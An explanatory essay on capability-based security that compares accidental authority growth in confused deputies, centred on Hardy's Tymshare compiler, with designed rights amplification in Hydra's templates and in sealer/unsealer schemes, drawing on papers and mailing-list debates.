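# Accidental and designed amplification of authority: confused deputies compared with Hydra, KeyKOS and sealers

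## Capabilities, authority, and what it means to amplify it

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which programs may read, change or run which files, devices and services. Usually, a program can pass on to other programs only the powers it already has, or fewer. But a request can also cause effects that its sender had no permission to cause, which amplifies the sender's authority. This can happen by accident when a program with broad powers of its own acts on a target that somebody else chose. Norm Hardy named this failure "the confused deputy" in 1988, after a compiler that overwrote a billing file. Amplification can also be deliberate. Several operating systems since the 1970s have let small pieces of code gain rights that their callers lack, because some ordinary services need them. The two cases can look much the same from outside, and the vocabulary for telling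 them apart comes mostly from research on capabilities, a way of organising access control that goes back to work by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn in the mid-1960s.

### One file, two programs

A shopkeeper has a file, `prices.txt`, and two programs that use it: an editor that changes the prices and a catalogue that displays them. The catalogue should be able to read the file but not write to it.

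Mainstream operating systems handle this with access control lists. Each file has a list of who may do what to it, and the system checks that list when a program tries to open the file. But "who" nearly always means a user account. Both programs run under the shopkeeper's account, so the list lets both write. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) wrote in *Capability Myths Demolished* that they knew of no access-list system that treated individual running programs as separate holders of access.

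In a capability system, each program holds references to objects, and the file carries no list. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and permits stated operations on it. The editor gets a reference that permits reading and writing, and the catalogue gets one that permits only reading. "Unforgeable" means that no program can make up a reference to something it cannot already reach. As Chip Morningstar points out in the Habitat Chronicles blog essay *What Are Capabilities?* (2017), a file's path name is forgeable, since any program can produce any string of characters. A C++ pointer is also forgeable, because a programmer can turn an arbitrary integer into one, but a Java object reference is not.

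A program can come by a capability in only a few ways: it creates the object, it starts life with the reference, or another program sends it one. A sender must already hold a reference to the receiver as well as one to the object, a requirement that Miller and colleagues list as Property F. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, the doctoral thesis behind much of the current terminology, sums up the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". (The "POSIX capabilities" of some Unix systems are something else. They are a fixed set of flags, and one of them allows its holder to change the owner of any file on the machine. A flag like that names no object in particular.)

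A capability identifies the object an operation is to act on, which is called designation, and also carries the permission to use that object. Under access lists, a program designates a file by name, and the permission to use the file reaches the system by a separate route. This difference is lost when access rights are drawn as a table with a row for each program and a column for each object. An access list is then a column and a program's stock of capabilities is a row, so the two can seem to hold the same information. Miller and colleagues call this view the Equivalence Myth and object that the table leaves out designation.

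*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) shows the difference with two Unix commands that each copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` passes two strings to `cp`. `cp` has to open the files itself, and because the strings could name any file, it needs the power to open every file the user can. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files first and passes them to `cat` already open. On Unix, `cat` still runs with all of the user's powers, but for this job it needs only those two open files.

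### Permission and authority

Suppose the shopkeeper has a capability system, and the catalogue holds a read-only reference to `prices.txt` and a reference to the editor. The editor writes into the file whatever text the catalogue sends. The catalogue has no permission to write to the file, but it can still change the prices through the editor.

A permission is an operation that the system lets a program perform directly. Authority is every effect a program can cause, directly or by getting other programs to act. Miller's thesis illustrates the distinction with this same arrangement, applied to the Unix password file. Authority depends on behaviour as well as permissions. If the editor is rewritten to reject text from the catalogue, the catalogue's authority shrinks although no permission has changed. A program's behaviour can also give its users much less authority than its own permissions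 would allow. Morningstar's example is the Unix `passwd` command, which has permission to delete the whole password file but only lets users change their passwords.

The distinction between permission and authority is old, but people still confuse the two. Nicol (2026), in *Permity*, proposed on a mailing list to cover both with one coined word, and Alan Karp replied with the example of a web server. Only the server and its administrator have permission to read the file that holds a home page, but every visitor sees the contents, so anyone who looked only at permissions would conclude that the file was a safe place for secrets. Miller replied that the existing words were fine and that the field had failed to teach the difference. The field has not always observed the difference either. *Capability Myths Demolished* uses "authority" for any ability to access a resource, including what the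 thesis calls permission.

For an auditor, the difference decides what is worth computing. Say the question is whether the catalogue could ever change the prices. Checking its current permissions is trivial and unsafe, because the route through the editor does not appear there. The exact answer, which Miller calls eventual authority (EA), depends on what every program involved will do, and nobody can calculate that in general. What one can calculate are supersets of it:

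EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

TA is the bound from topology alone. The analyst looks only at which programs hold references to which others and assumes that every program might do anything those references allow. TA is easy to compute, and an effect outside it cannot happen, at least through the system's official channels. But it also flags many harmless arrangements as unsafe, including the one in which the editor rejects the catalogue's text. BA is tighter because it also takes account of the behaviour of programs the analyst has read and is prepared to rely on, and it is still safe. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later replaced Miller's informal definitions with formal ones for a small object-oriented language.

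Ambient authority is authority that takes effect without the program saying which of its permissions it is using. A Unix program that opens a file presents no credential, and the call succeeds or fails. Miller and colleagues compare this to a world of doors that have no keys and open only for people who are allowed through. If a program serves two parties, has permissions from both, and cannot say which permission it is using, it can use one party's permission to open a file that the other party named.

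Two more of the seven properties that Miller and colleagues use to compare systems bear on this. Property D, "no ambient authority", requires a program to select the permission it exercises. Property A, "no designation without authority", requires that naming an object always convey the access to it. A implies D because every request has to designate its object, and if the designation carries the permission, making the request selects that permission. D does not imply A. Someone with a ring of keys selects a key for each door, but the keys and doors are still separate, and a person who tries every key until one turns faces the original danger again. Miller and colleagues think the problem is hopeless without D. They think A removes its common form, in which someone designates an object that they could not have used themselves, but that neither property stops people from writing bad programs.

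### Passing on less, and getting back more

Attenuation is passing on less authority than one holds, as with the catalogue's read-only reference. A small program placed between the recipient and the object can also limit authority. David Redell's "caretaker" of 1974, for example, forwards messages to an object until the person who set it up switches it off.

Delegation normally attenuates (reduces) authority, and some systems enforce this. In *safeL4* (2026), a microkernel (a minimal operating-system core), each derived capability carries a subset of its parent's rights, so rights never increase from parent to descendant. Every capability traces back to a root that the kernel created at start-up. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents by limiting an agent that acts for a chain of delegators to the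 authority they all share.

A file service shows the limits of attenuation. When a customer requests a new file, the service builds one out of disk blocks and an index, and returns a reference to it. That reference has to identify the file but must not give access to the blocks, because the customer could then scramble the index. Later the customer passes the reference back with a request for the next line. The service now has to reach the blocks, but the reference carries only the customer's rights, and attenuation cannot restore the rights the service removed.

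In the university lecture *Amplification*, Douglas Jones (2005) calls this the "access-rights amplification problem" and credits it to Anita Jones's *Protection in Programmed Systems* (1973). According to *The Hydra System*, a chapter of Henry Levy's 1984 book on capability computers, every type manager must be able to reduce the rights in a reference it gives out and recover them when the reference comes back. A type manager is the set of procedures that alone may handle the internal representation of one type of object. If the service instead kept a private table of full-strength references to every file it had made, it would have standing access to all its customers' files, including those nobody had asked it to touch.

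### Three things called amplification

In Hydra, an operating system built at Carnegie-Mellon University in the 1970s, the kernel performs rights amplification. When a caller passes a procedure a reference to an object, the kernel checks the reference and gives the procedure a reference to the same object with more rights. The procedure qualifies for the additional rights through a special capability called a template.

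People who design capability languages mostly use the term differently, to mean that two references together give access that neither gives alone. A thread on the Spritely Institute's forum, *"Rights Amplification" term alternate?*, gives the examples of a can with a can-opener and an encrypted file with the program that decrypts it. In *Cerisier* (2026), a formal model of a capability machine, a sealed capability is unusable until an instruction combines it with an unsealing capability of the matching type. Later in the thread, Miller gave the exact condition for a third reference composed from two others, one giving authority X and the other authority Y. In many useful compositions, the third reference's authority lies within X ∪ Y, and often the purpose is to reduce authority. Amplification is the special case in which the third reference gives some authority outside X ∪ Y.

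The thread began because Karp had noticed that newcomers take "rights amplification" to mean boosting a single capability. Hydra does look that way to a caller, but even there the extra rights come from a separate template, which the kernel combines with the capability. Hardy's term for rights amplification was "synergy". Miller preferred "amplification" because it pairs with "attenuation", as in an electric circuit.

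Then there is growth through behaviour alone, where a program's conduct lets a requester cause an effect that the requester had no permission for. No reference gains rights and nothing comes unsealed. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the confused deputy in these terms. Write (o, r) for the right r on object o, and Priv for the set of rights that a party holds. A user U and a deputy D make a case of it when

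(o, r) ∉ Priv(U) and (o, r) ∈ Priv(D),

and D exercises (o, r) as a consequence of a request from U.

This definition is clean but too broad. Karp's web server meets every condition each time it delivers a page, and so does `passwd`. The definition omits purpose. A confused deputy is a program that has authority from more than one source and uses one source's authority for another's purpose. Miller's account in the *Permity* exchange allows for purpose, since it treats the confused deputy as one of many bugs in which a participant ends up with more authority than anyone intended.

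*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) would forbid the whole pattern. If a request starts with a set of privileges C₀, no later step may use a privilege outside C₀. The rule responds to a reasonable worry that capabilities handle the classical case of a single call, but a program that carries out many steps may hold several unrelated sources of authority at once. Read literally, though, the rule also stops the file service from using its own disk blocks, because they were never among the customer's privileges.

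In its technical senses, "amplification" means the kernel's addition of rights or the combination of references. In a confused deputy, authority grows through behaviour. Amplification can be defined more broadly, to cover all three, as any step after which a request or a program can cause effects that its starting permissions did not allow. The labels "accidental" and "designed" do not come from the literature. Accidental amplification is growth that no one specified, and it arises from the way broad authority and outside requests combine. Designed amplification is growth that a system provides on purpose through an amplifier, a specific thing, such as a template or an unsealer, that makes the growth possible for whoever holds it.

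Designed amplification can still become accidental. Miller holds that in capability systems inadvertent confused deputies arise only from amplification, so the way to find them is to examine the amplifiers. Amplification is not necessarily easy to check even when it is confined to trusted code. *Lambda-RBAC* (2007), a study of a programming language with built-in access roles, observes that if trusted code may raise rights anywhere, a system's guarantees become harder to understand as that code grows. It proposes a convention under which an earlier check must justify every increase, so that an unjustified one shows up as an error. Any amplification, accidental or designed, can therefore be examined by asking what grows and where that is written down.

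## The Tymshare compiler that overwrote a billing file

Norm Hardy's confused deputy was a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The incident happened in about 1977. Hardy calls his account in *The Confused Deputy* "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details. Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix does.

The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. A user started it by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT` and could also name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues wanted to know which language features people used, so they had the compiler record statistics in a file called `(SYSX)STAT`, whose name they hard-coded in the compiler. The compiler needed permission to write in SYSX, so they gave it a "home files license", a mark on the compiler's file that let the program write to files in its own directory.

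The billing records were in the same directory, in `(SYSX)BILL`. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. When the compiler tried to open `(SYSX)BILL` for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records. Hardy does not say whether the user meant any harm.

| | Contribution to the write | Permission to write to `(SYSX)BILL` |
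|---|---|---|
| User | The name of the file | None |
| Compiler | The request to open the file, and the text written to it | The home files license, which covered SYSX |
| Operating system's check | Approval of the request | None of its own; it accepted the license without regard to who had chosen the file |

Hardy traces the overwrite to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler had the user's permissions because the user ran it, and it had the license because its installers gave it one. Its programmers meant it to use the license for the statistics and the user's permissions for the debugging output. But a request to open a file could not specify which authority to use, and either was enough for the request to succeed.

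### Why Hardy blames no line of code

The code that wrote the debugging output opened whatever file the user named. That was correct when its author wrote it, because the compiler had no permissions beyond the user's. Hardy says it became wrong when he and his colleagues added the license. Adding the license required no change to the output code, and because the license was a mark on the compiler's file, a programmer could have read all of the compiler's code without learning that the license existed.

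To find the fault in advance, someone would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file and ask whose permission that write should use. Hardy adds that even after all these cases were identified, it was not clear what to do.

The license let anyone who ran the compiler cause a write to `(SYSX)STAT` that they could not have made themselves, as Hardy's group intended. It was therefore a crude form of designed amplification. But it covered a whole directory when the compiler needed only one file, and it applied to every request to open a file when only the statistics code needed it. This excess authority let the compiler overwrite `(SYSX)BILL` when a user named that file.

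### The repairs that failed

The compiler could check the name it receives. It could refuse files in other directories, but people had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse files in SYSX, but the output code was written before anyone had invented that name, and a person with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse only `(SYSX)BILL`, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to modify the compiler whenever a new one appeared. With any of these checks, the compiler has to guess from a file's name whether the user may write to it, even though the operating system already has a record of who may.

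Limiting the compiler's license to `(SYSX)STAT` would have saved the billing records, but a user could still have named `(SYSX)STAT` as the debugging file and wiped out the statistics. Hardy warns anyone attempting a solution without capabilities that the statistics file needs protection too. Giving a deputy less authority limits what misuse can destroy, but misuse is still possible while the deputy has any authority that its callers lack.

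Tymshare also kept adjusting the operating system's rule for opening files. Every clause that allowed a new category of access opened security holes in programs that had been secure, and every restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote the rule down, it needed fourteen boolean operators. More operators would not have solved the compiler's problem, because its request to open `(SYSX)STAT` came from the same program, for the same user, and named the same file, whether the purpose was to record statistics or to dump debugging output. A rule based only on those facts has to allow both or refuse both.

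Hardy's group then added a "switch hats" system call that let a program select one of its two authorities before opening a file. This fixes the original case, because the compiler selects the user's authority before writing debugging output, and the request to open `(SYSX)BILL` fails. However, some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also had authority over things other than files, through separate mechanisms. Hardy found no obvious way to generalise the call, and the changes it required affected more than one part of the system. Someone also still has to check every place where the compiler writes a file to make sure it selects the right authority.

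Hardy leaves it as an exercise to show that access lists do not solve the problem. The essay *ACLs don't* attributes the general failure of access control lists to a loss of information, because when more than two parties interact, what is needed for a correct decision is lost as messages pass between them. It traces two common attacks on websites to this flaw. Karp, a long-standing advocate of capabilities, makes a weaker claim. He has worked through about ten such hazards and thinks access lists can be made to handle each one, but with much more complexity than capabilities and, in one case, by breaking the law.

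### Passing the file instead of its name

In Hardy's repair, the installers give the compiler a capability to the statistics file, and the user passes it a second capability to the file that should receive the debugging output. The compiler writes statistics through the first and debugging output through the second, and it needs no file names. A user who cannot write to `(SYSX)BILL` has no capability for writing to it, and so cannot pass one to the compiler.

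Hardy saw a sign of poor design in the old arrangement because one mechanism specified which file the compiler should write and another authorised it to write there. A capability does both, and it also makes the compiler easier to audit. At each write, a reader can see which reference the code uses and where that reference came from, without having to know what marks an administrator has put on the compiler's file.

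Present-day Unix allows something close to this, for example when the shell opens files for `cat`. In lecture slides from the University of Texas, also called *The Confused Deputy*, a small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes it to the compiler in the same way. Unix refers to an open file by a number, but the compiler can't gain access to another file by guessing a number. The compiler must also run without broad permissions of its own for the protection to work.

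Hardy had a stake in the argument because he was senior architect at Key Logic and the article recommends KeyKOS, the capability system he built. He reports that capability systems usually turned out smaller than equivalent access-list systems and performed excellently, but he gives no measurements. Anyone can check his case against the compiler, however, by following the steps and seeing that the write succeeds. It is harder to settle whether the repair works for deputies in general.

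The repaired compiler still holds its own capability to the statistics file. Jagadeesan, Pitcher and Riely (2012) point out that even with capabilities, someone must decide whether a deputy may add its own capabilities to a request that another party started. Their example is the web browser, which acts for both its user and the code on the pages the user visits. When a page triggers a request to another site, the browser may attach the user's cookies for that site, including those that show the user is logged in. An attacker's page can therefore send a request that the other site mistakes for the user's own. This attack is called cross-site request forgery.

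### A definition that can be tested

In 2016, Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, set out to prove how much capabilities prevent. They used a miniature programming language in which every memory location has an owner and every piece of code runs at some level of authority. Code may write to a location only if its level is at least as high as the owner's. Under their access-control rules, the check comes when the code tries to write. Under their capability rules it comes earlier, when the code obtains a reference that it could write with, so code never holds a write reference that it may not use. (In most object-capability systems there is no such check, and whoever has the reference can use it.)

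Both sets of rules stop code from writing where it has no permission. But at Tymshare the compiler did have permission, so a definition of the attack has to describe the adversary's influence. Let E be a program with a gap where the adversary can insert any code, and let E[c] be the program with code c inserted. Every run starts from the same memory. E is free from confused-deputy attacks if, for every c that lets the program finish, and every location r that the adversary wants to change, at least one of these conditions holds:

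1. **No control.** Any other code c′ that lets the program finish leaves the same final value in r.
2. **Direct write.** Some code c″, running alone at the adversary's own level, can leave that same value in r.

If the first holds, the adversary cannot influence what happens to r, and if the second holds, it does not need a deputy.

The compiler fails this test under access control because a user who names a protected file can change what gets written there by supplying different source programs, even though the user could not have written any of those contents directly. It passes under the capability rules because the user must obtain a write reference before supplying it, which requires permission to write to that location, so the second condition holds. Hardy's claim is therefore a theorem for the attack in his story, at least in this language.

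### A deputy with only capabilities

The theorem does not extend to every deputy. Suppose the adversary can write to a location a but not to r. The deputy holds a capability for writing to r, and its entire program is

r := a

The adversary puts 42 in a, and the deputy copies it into r. If the adversary had put 41 in a, r would hold 41. The first condition fails because the adversary controls the result, and the second fails because the adversary cannot write to r. Yet the adversary never obtained a forbidden reference, and the deputy wrote only to the location its programmer had chosen. Rajani and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the web server passes them to a database that the attacker could not reach.

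The adversary doesn't have to supply the value. In another of their examples, the deputy writes 41 to r if a is true and 42 otherwise, so the adversary chooses between two constants in the deputy's own code.

Rajani and colleagues distinguish explicit designation, in which the adversary gives the deputy the reference to the target, from implicit designation, in which the deputy already has the reference and the adversary affects what it writes. Capabilities stop only the explicit attacks. Their theorem guarantees protection against both, but it requires that neither the deputy's code nor the initial memory contain a reference to a protected location that the adversary wants to change. A deputy under these restrictions can never write to such a location. They say that the restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Hardy's repaired compiler would violate the restrictions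 because it has to hold a reference to the statistics file.

The definition also classes some correct programs as confused deputies. For example, a compiler that bills users by the size of their source files must let every user influence the billing file. Rajani and colleagues therefore let a programmer mark a section of code as "endorsed", meaning that it intentionally acts on the adversary's input, and they exempt that section from the test. This distinction is close to the one between designed and accidental amplification. But the mark records only the programmer's intention, so the proof does not rule out a bug in endorsed billing code that lets a user write any amount.

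### How this relates to information flow

Without endorsement, the definition is close to information-flow integrity, an older and stricter requirement. A program has this property if the memory an adversary can write to does not affect the final contents of the memory the adversary cannot write to. Rajani and colleagues prove that integrity implies freedom from confused-deputy attacks, and that the converse is false.

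The counterexample is the same copying program, r := a, with no gap for the adversary's code. Integrity compares runs that start from different memories, so the program fails it because a different starting value in a gives a different final value in r. The confused-deputy definition compares runs with different adversary code in the same starting memory, so the program passes trivially because there is nowhere to insert that code. The difference between the definitions is small. The confused-deputy definition still requires, in effect, that the adversary's code have no influence on a location the adversary cannot write, unless the programmer has endorsed that influence.

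This suggests a different defence, tracking where values come from. Each value carries a label for the least trusted source that contributed to it, and the system blocks writes of values from untrusted sources to protected locations. The simpler version tracks values only as they are copied. The full version also labels the branch of the program that is running, to detect when the adversary's input determined which branch was taken.

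| Attack | Access control | Capabilities | Tracking of copied values | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user designates the file to overwrite | Not prevented | Prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| The deputy copies the user's value into its own file | Not prevented | Not prevented | Prevented | Prevented |
| The user's value decides which constant the deputy writes | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented | Prevented |

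Full tracking prevents every attack under the definition with endorsement, without restricting the deputy's references. It has more run-time overhead and also halts some harmless programs, including some with no adversary.

### The reply from the capability side

Members of *cap-talk*, a mailing list about capabilities, were still discussing the 2016 paper in October 2026. Much of their disagreement is about what should count as a confused deputy. In *Confused deputy*, from a thread that July, Karp (2026) described one as a program that uses its permissions on a resource somebody else designated. By that definition, r := a is not a confused deputy, because the programmer chose r, though it may be a bad program for other reasons.

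An earlier exchange concerned the same point. In *Is this a confused deputy?*, Karp (2025) imagined that Alice keeps a file for each letter of the alphabet and stores each word in the files for the letters it contains. Bob's service tells her which files to update. If Bob names an unrelated file, Alice overwrites it with her own permissions. Karp proposed that Bob designate files only by capabilities that Alice had given him. Mike Stay replied that this would limit the damage to the word files, but Bob could still have her put a word in the file for a letter it lacks. Karp answered that the issue was whether Bob could make Alice write to a file she did not want written, and that the correctness of Bob's answers was a separate matter.

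I find neither definition quite right.

Karp's definition leaves out SQL injection, where the server clearly uses its own authority for the attacker's purpose. Before endorsement is added, the 2016 definition treats a public suggestion box like an injection attack, since both let strangers affect a file they cannot write directly. The two differ in the purpose for which the deputy holds its authority, which neither a capability nor a label on a value records.

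A capability system can contain a confused deputy even on Karp's narrower definition. Karp opened the July thread by asking for a proof that this was impossible, and William Leslie replied with a counterexample in which a deputy keeps its capabilities in a table and lets the client choose one. If the Tymshare compiler kept capabilities to both system files in a table under the names STAT and BILL, and let a user choose the debugging file by one of those names, a user could enter BILL and the compiler would overwrite the billing records again. Choosing capabilities by name separates designation from permission, which capabilities were meant to prevent.

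Mark Miller answered in the same thread that a deputy is safe if it uses only capabilities for designation. He called this a severe restriction that many normal deputies do not satisfy, though he thought most of them were safe anyway. The restriction is milder than the condition in the 2016 theorem, because the deputy may keep references of its own, but it covers only attacks in which the adversary picks the target. For formal work, Miller pointed to Spiessens's thesis *Patterns of Safe Collaboration* (2007), which has a section on "Deputies that cannot be Confused". Spiessens built a tool that calculates how the trusted parts of a program must limit their behaviour to keep the program safe while still doing their jobs.

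Miller's looser rule of thumb is that a deputy is probably not vulnerable if it does no rights amplification. A sealed box, which opens only for the holder of a matching unsealer, best illustrates the reason. In a discussion that began with Karp (2019), *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, Karp observed that Hardy's problem returns if the user passes the compiler a sealed box containing a capability to the billing file. The user can't open the box but can still use it to designate the file. Karp considered it a bug for the compiler to accept a box there. Christopher Lemmer Webber warned in particular against a deputy that keeps a "bucket of unsealers" and tries each one until something opens.

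Webber also described a bot that rewrites blog posts in silly capitals. The blog's owner lets it unseal private posts, and anyone may point it at a post and have the result mailed to them, so someone who cannot read a private post can get its text through the bot. Kevin Reid proposed a separate instance of the bot for each grant of access, so that a stranger could not invoke the one that reads private posts. Webber doubted that users would pick the right instance.

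Miller agreed that amplification makes confused deputies possible, but thought it unlikely to cause one by accident. He remembered discussing the hazard at HP, because a system called Client Utility used rights amplification everywhere. He did not think he and his colleagues had ever seen an accidental confused deputy caused by rights amplification within an object-capability system, but said they had not looked very hard.

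## Hydra: extra rights through templates held by a type's own procedures

A research group at Carnegie-Mellon University built Hydra between 1971 and 1977 as the kernel for C.mmp, a machine that connected up to sixteen minicomputers to one shared memory. The kernel had no file system because its designers wanted users to write file systems, directories and schedulers as ordinary programs. Eventually several of each ran side by side. A file system needs access to the internal data of files that other users may only use through its procedures. Most systems provide this access by adding the file system's code to a privileged kernel, but Hydra provided it through a template held by the file system's procedures.

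Everything in Hydra is an object with a unique name, a type, a block of data and a C-list, which is a numbered list of capabilities for other objects. Each capability names one object and has 24 bits, one for each right. Sixteen of the rights are generic and mean the same thing for every object. LOADRTS, for example, lets the holder copy a capability out of the object's C-list, and PUTRTS lets the holder write into its data. The other eight are auxiliary, and whoever defines a type decides what they mean for objects of that type.

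Programs run as procedures. Each call creates a new protection domain, the set of capabilities that the running code can use. The domain starts with the procedure's own capabilities and, from the caller, only those passed as arguments. The Tymshare compiler had every permission of the user who ran it, whereas a Hydra compiler would get a capability for one source file and return a capability for one object file.

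### What a template contains

Hydra's designers called a type manager a subsystem. A subsystem gives its users capabilities that lack the generic rights for looking inside an object, whereas other systems sealed the object at this point. When a user passes such a capability back as an argument, the subsystem's procedure recovers the missing rights through an amplification template.

Cohen and Jefferson, in *Protection in the Hydra Operating System* (1975), describe templates as prototype capabilities. An amplification template occupies a slot in the procedure's C-list where an argument will go, and it has three fields:

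- **Type:** the type of object that the argument must be.
- **Required rights:** the rights that the caller's capability must already include.
- **New rights:** the rights that the procedure's capability will have.

If the type matches and the caller passes all the required rights, the kernel gives the procedure a capability for the same object with the new rights. Otherwise the call fails. The procedure gets a few of the new rights only if the caller passed them too. The new rights replace the caller's, so the procedure may lack a right that the caller passed.

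A type in Hydra is itself an object, and to make a template for it, a program needs a capability for that object that includes a right called TMPLRTS. Programs can copy templates from one C-list to another just as they copy capabilities, so the subsystem is responsible for keeping its templates private. Anyone else who obtained a template could put it in their own procedure and open any object of that type for which they held a capability with the required rights. Cohen and Jefferson expect that no subsystem will ever make its amplification templates generally available, and the kernel never releases the ones for its own types.

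### Appending to a Datafile

The worked example is a type called Datafile, which keeps its text in smaller Data objects and holds the capabilities for them in its C-list. The procedure Datafile-Append takes a Datafile and a Data object, and appends the contents of the second to the first. The procedure's C-list has a capability for the page of code, a simpler template that only checks that one argument is a Data object, and an amplification template for the Datafile. The kernel attaches no meaning to auxiliary right 2, but it serves as the "append right" for Datafiles because the amplification template requires it.

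Cohen and Jefferson describe the new rights only as those the procedure needs to manipulate the file's contents. Suppose that it fills up the last Data object and adds another when there is no more room. It then needs LOADRTS to reach the last Data object, APPRTS to add a capability to the end of the C-list, and MDFYRTS, which Hydra demands for every change to an object. A successful call goes like this:

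| Capability for the Datafile | Rights |
|---|---|
| What the caller passes | Append (auxiliary right 2), MDFYRTS |
| What the template requires | Append |
| What the procedure receives | LOADRTS, APPRTS, MDFYRTS |
| What the caller holds after the return | Append, MDFYRTS |

The kernel creates the new domain, copies in the capability for the code page, and compares each argument with its template. It checks the rights with a single operation on the 24 bits. When the procedure returns, the kernel destroys the domain and the stronger capability with it. The caller's capability never changes. The extra rights could outlast the call only if the procedure stored a copy of the stronger capability somewhere permanent, which would require another right, ENVRTS, that this template does not give it.

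Suppose a colleague has a capability for the same Datafile that lets her read it but lacks the append right. If she passes it to Datafile-Append, the kernel finds that r is not a subset of c, destroys the unfinished domain and reports that the call failed, before any of the procedure's code has run. The same thing happens if she passes a directory instead of a Datafile.

If Tymshare's billing records had been a Datafile, a user would have needed to pass a capability with the append right, not just the file's name, to overwrite them. Tymshare's license also applied to every file the compiler opened, while a template applies to one argument of one call. But the protection depends on which required rights the subsystem's author chose. If the author had left the required rights empty, a colleague whose capability included MDFYRTS but not the append right could have got Datafile-Append to write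 to the file. The procedure would then have been a confused deputy that used only capabilities.

### Is the "technical exception" a breach?

Hydra lets a caller control which objects a procedure can use and what it can do with them. Amplification is an exception because it may give the procedure more rights to an object than the caller passed, or even had. Cohen and Jefferson call this a "technical exception" and argue that it does not breach security, because a template adds rights only to objects the caller has already passed, which limits the possible damage to those objects. They also say that any procedure with a template counts as part of the type's subsystem, and that a user who does not trust a subsystem should probably not use it.

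Cohen and Jefferson's claim that a template does not allow a procedure to acquire new capabilities is too strong as worded, because objects contain capabilities for other objects. In *HYDRA/C.mmp* (1981), a retrospective by three of the designers, Wulf, Levin and Harbison build a small type called Box. A Box holds one capability of any kind, and users cannot look inside. The procedure Withdraw gets full rights to the Box through its template, takes out the capability and returns it to the caller. If that capability is for a payroll file, Withdraw has acquired it through the template rather than as an argument, and the caller now has access to the file. This is the intended use of a Box, and Withdraw demands its own auxiliary right before it will run.

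Their claim is right if "the objects passed" includes everything a procedure can reach through those objects, and they use that wider wording shortly before. The difference hardly matters for a Datafile, whose C-list leads only to its own Data objects. But a directory may hold capabilities for hundreds of files, and a directory procedure could damage those files too, as far as the rights in the stored capabilities allow.

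Amplification also interferes with revocation. Cohen and Jefferson planned to let people share an object through an alias, a link that the owner could break later. Breaking it while a subsystem procedure was changing the object might leave the object inconsistent, so they designed amplified capabilities to point past the alias to the object itself. They recognized that if an unscrupulous subsystem gave away its template, anyone with an aliased capability could turn it into a direct one and keep access after the owner broke the alias. A template can therefore extend how long access lasts as well as what it allows. The aliases were unfinished in 1975, and in 1981 Wulf and colleagues still listed revocation among the problems they had not addressed.

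The claim about trust is partly true by definition, because if every procedure with a template belongs to the subsystem, no outsider can have one. But the kernel does not enforce this definition, and Wulf and colleagues admit that Hydra had no way of determining when a procedure "belongs" to a subsystem. According to *The Hydra System*, one subsystem could also own amplification templates for several types. An auditor can therefore use the definition to decide whose code to distrust if something goes wrong, but not to find that code.

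For the Box, Wulf and colleagues do the search by hand. A setup procedure creates the type, makes the amplification template and copies it into Deposit and Withdraw. It then returns a capability for the type object to the builder, and the two templates that are safe to publish, which let other people create Boxes and check that an argument is a Box. It does not return the amplification template. Anyone who later wanted one would need a capability for the type object, with which they could make a new template or copy the existing one out of Deposit or Withdraw, since the type object's C-list leads to both procedures. Ordinary users never need this capability because the kernel can find the right procedure from the Box itself.

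The builder has the only capability for the type object and has to keep it somewhere. In a private catalogue, it is as safe as the catalogue subsystem, which is more code for an auditor to read. The builder could instead put it inside a procedure that demands proof of identity before handing it over, which the auditor would then have to read. The remaining code is short. Deposit and Withdraw each make three kernel calls, which move a capability in or out of the Box, save the Box to disk, and return. Cohen and Jefferson's claim about trust is therefore correct for the Box, but this depends on the builder's care with the capability for the type object.

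### The rights that no template can restore

Even an honest subsystem can have bugs. Cohen and Jefferson imagine a user who urgently needs a printed listing of a Datafile that took her a long time to build. She hears that Datafile-List, the procedure that prints Datafiles, has a new bug that might zero out the file. Copying the file first with Datafile-Copy is no help because that procedure might have the same bug. She could remove the rights to write from the capability she passes to Datafile-List, but the procedure's template may put them back.

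MDFYRTS solves her problem. Each kernel operation that changes an object requires this right as well as the specific one, so writing data takes both PUTRTS and MDFYRTS. An amplified capability includes MDFYRTS only if the template and the caller's capability both include it. If N is the set of rights that Hydra treats in this way, the procedure receives

(n \ N) ∪ (n ∩ c ∩ N)

The user removes MDFYRTS from the capability before she passes it. Datafile-List can still get the rights it needs to read the file, but it cannot change the file. Nor can it change the Data objects inside, because a capability that it loads through one without MDFYRTS loses MDFYRTS too. (In the system as it then ran, a separate right did this second job. Cohen and Jefferson describe the two as one for simplicity.)

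This lets a Hydra caller refuse to let a procedure modify an object, whatever rights the template specifies. Tymshare's users had no such control, because they could not run the compiler without its license.

Cohen and Jefferson mention a gap in the guarantee in a note. Datafile-List might already have its own capability for the same Datafile, with MDFYRTS, perhaps because the subsystem kept one when it created the file. To rule this out for a new file, the user must call the initialising procedure through a capability that lacks both MDFYRTS and ENVRTS. The kernel then removes both rights from every capability that the procedure brings with it. The procedure can put only newly made objects and anything she passes for the purpose into the file, and it cannot leave a capability for them anywhere else.

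Protecting the caller limits what the subsystem can do. Datafile-List could make later calls faster by compacting or reorganising a file before printing it, but without MDFYRTS it can only reorganise a copy, leaving the original unchanged. The subsystem's author can avoid this by adding MDFYRTS to the template's required rights. A call without that right then fails, so each user has to decide whether to trust the procedure with it or do without the listing.

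Hydra's actual file system required the same choice. Its designers wanted to record when someone last read a file, which changes the file. They decided that a caller without the right to modify a file could still open it for reading, but the procedure would then leave the date unchanged. They also had to avoid using a lock at that point, because taking a lock counts as a modification in Hydra.

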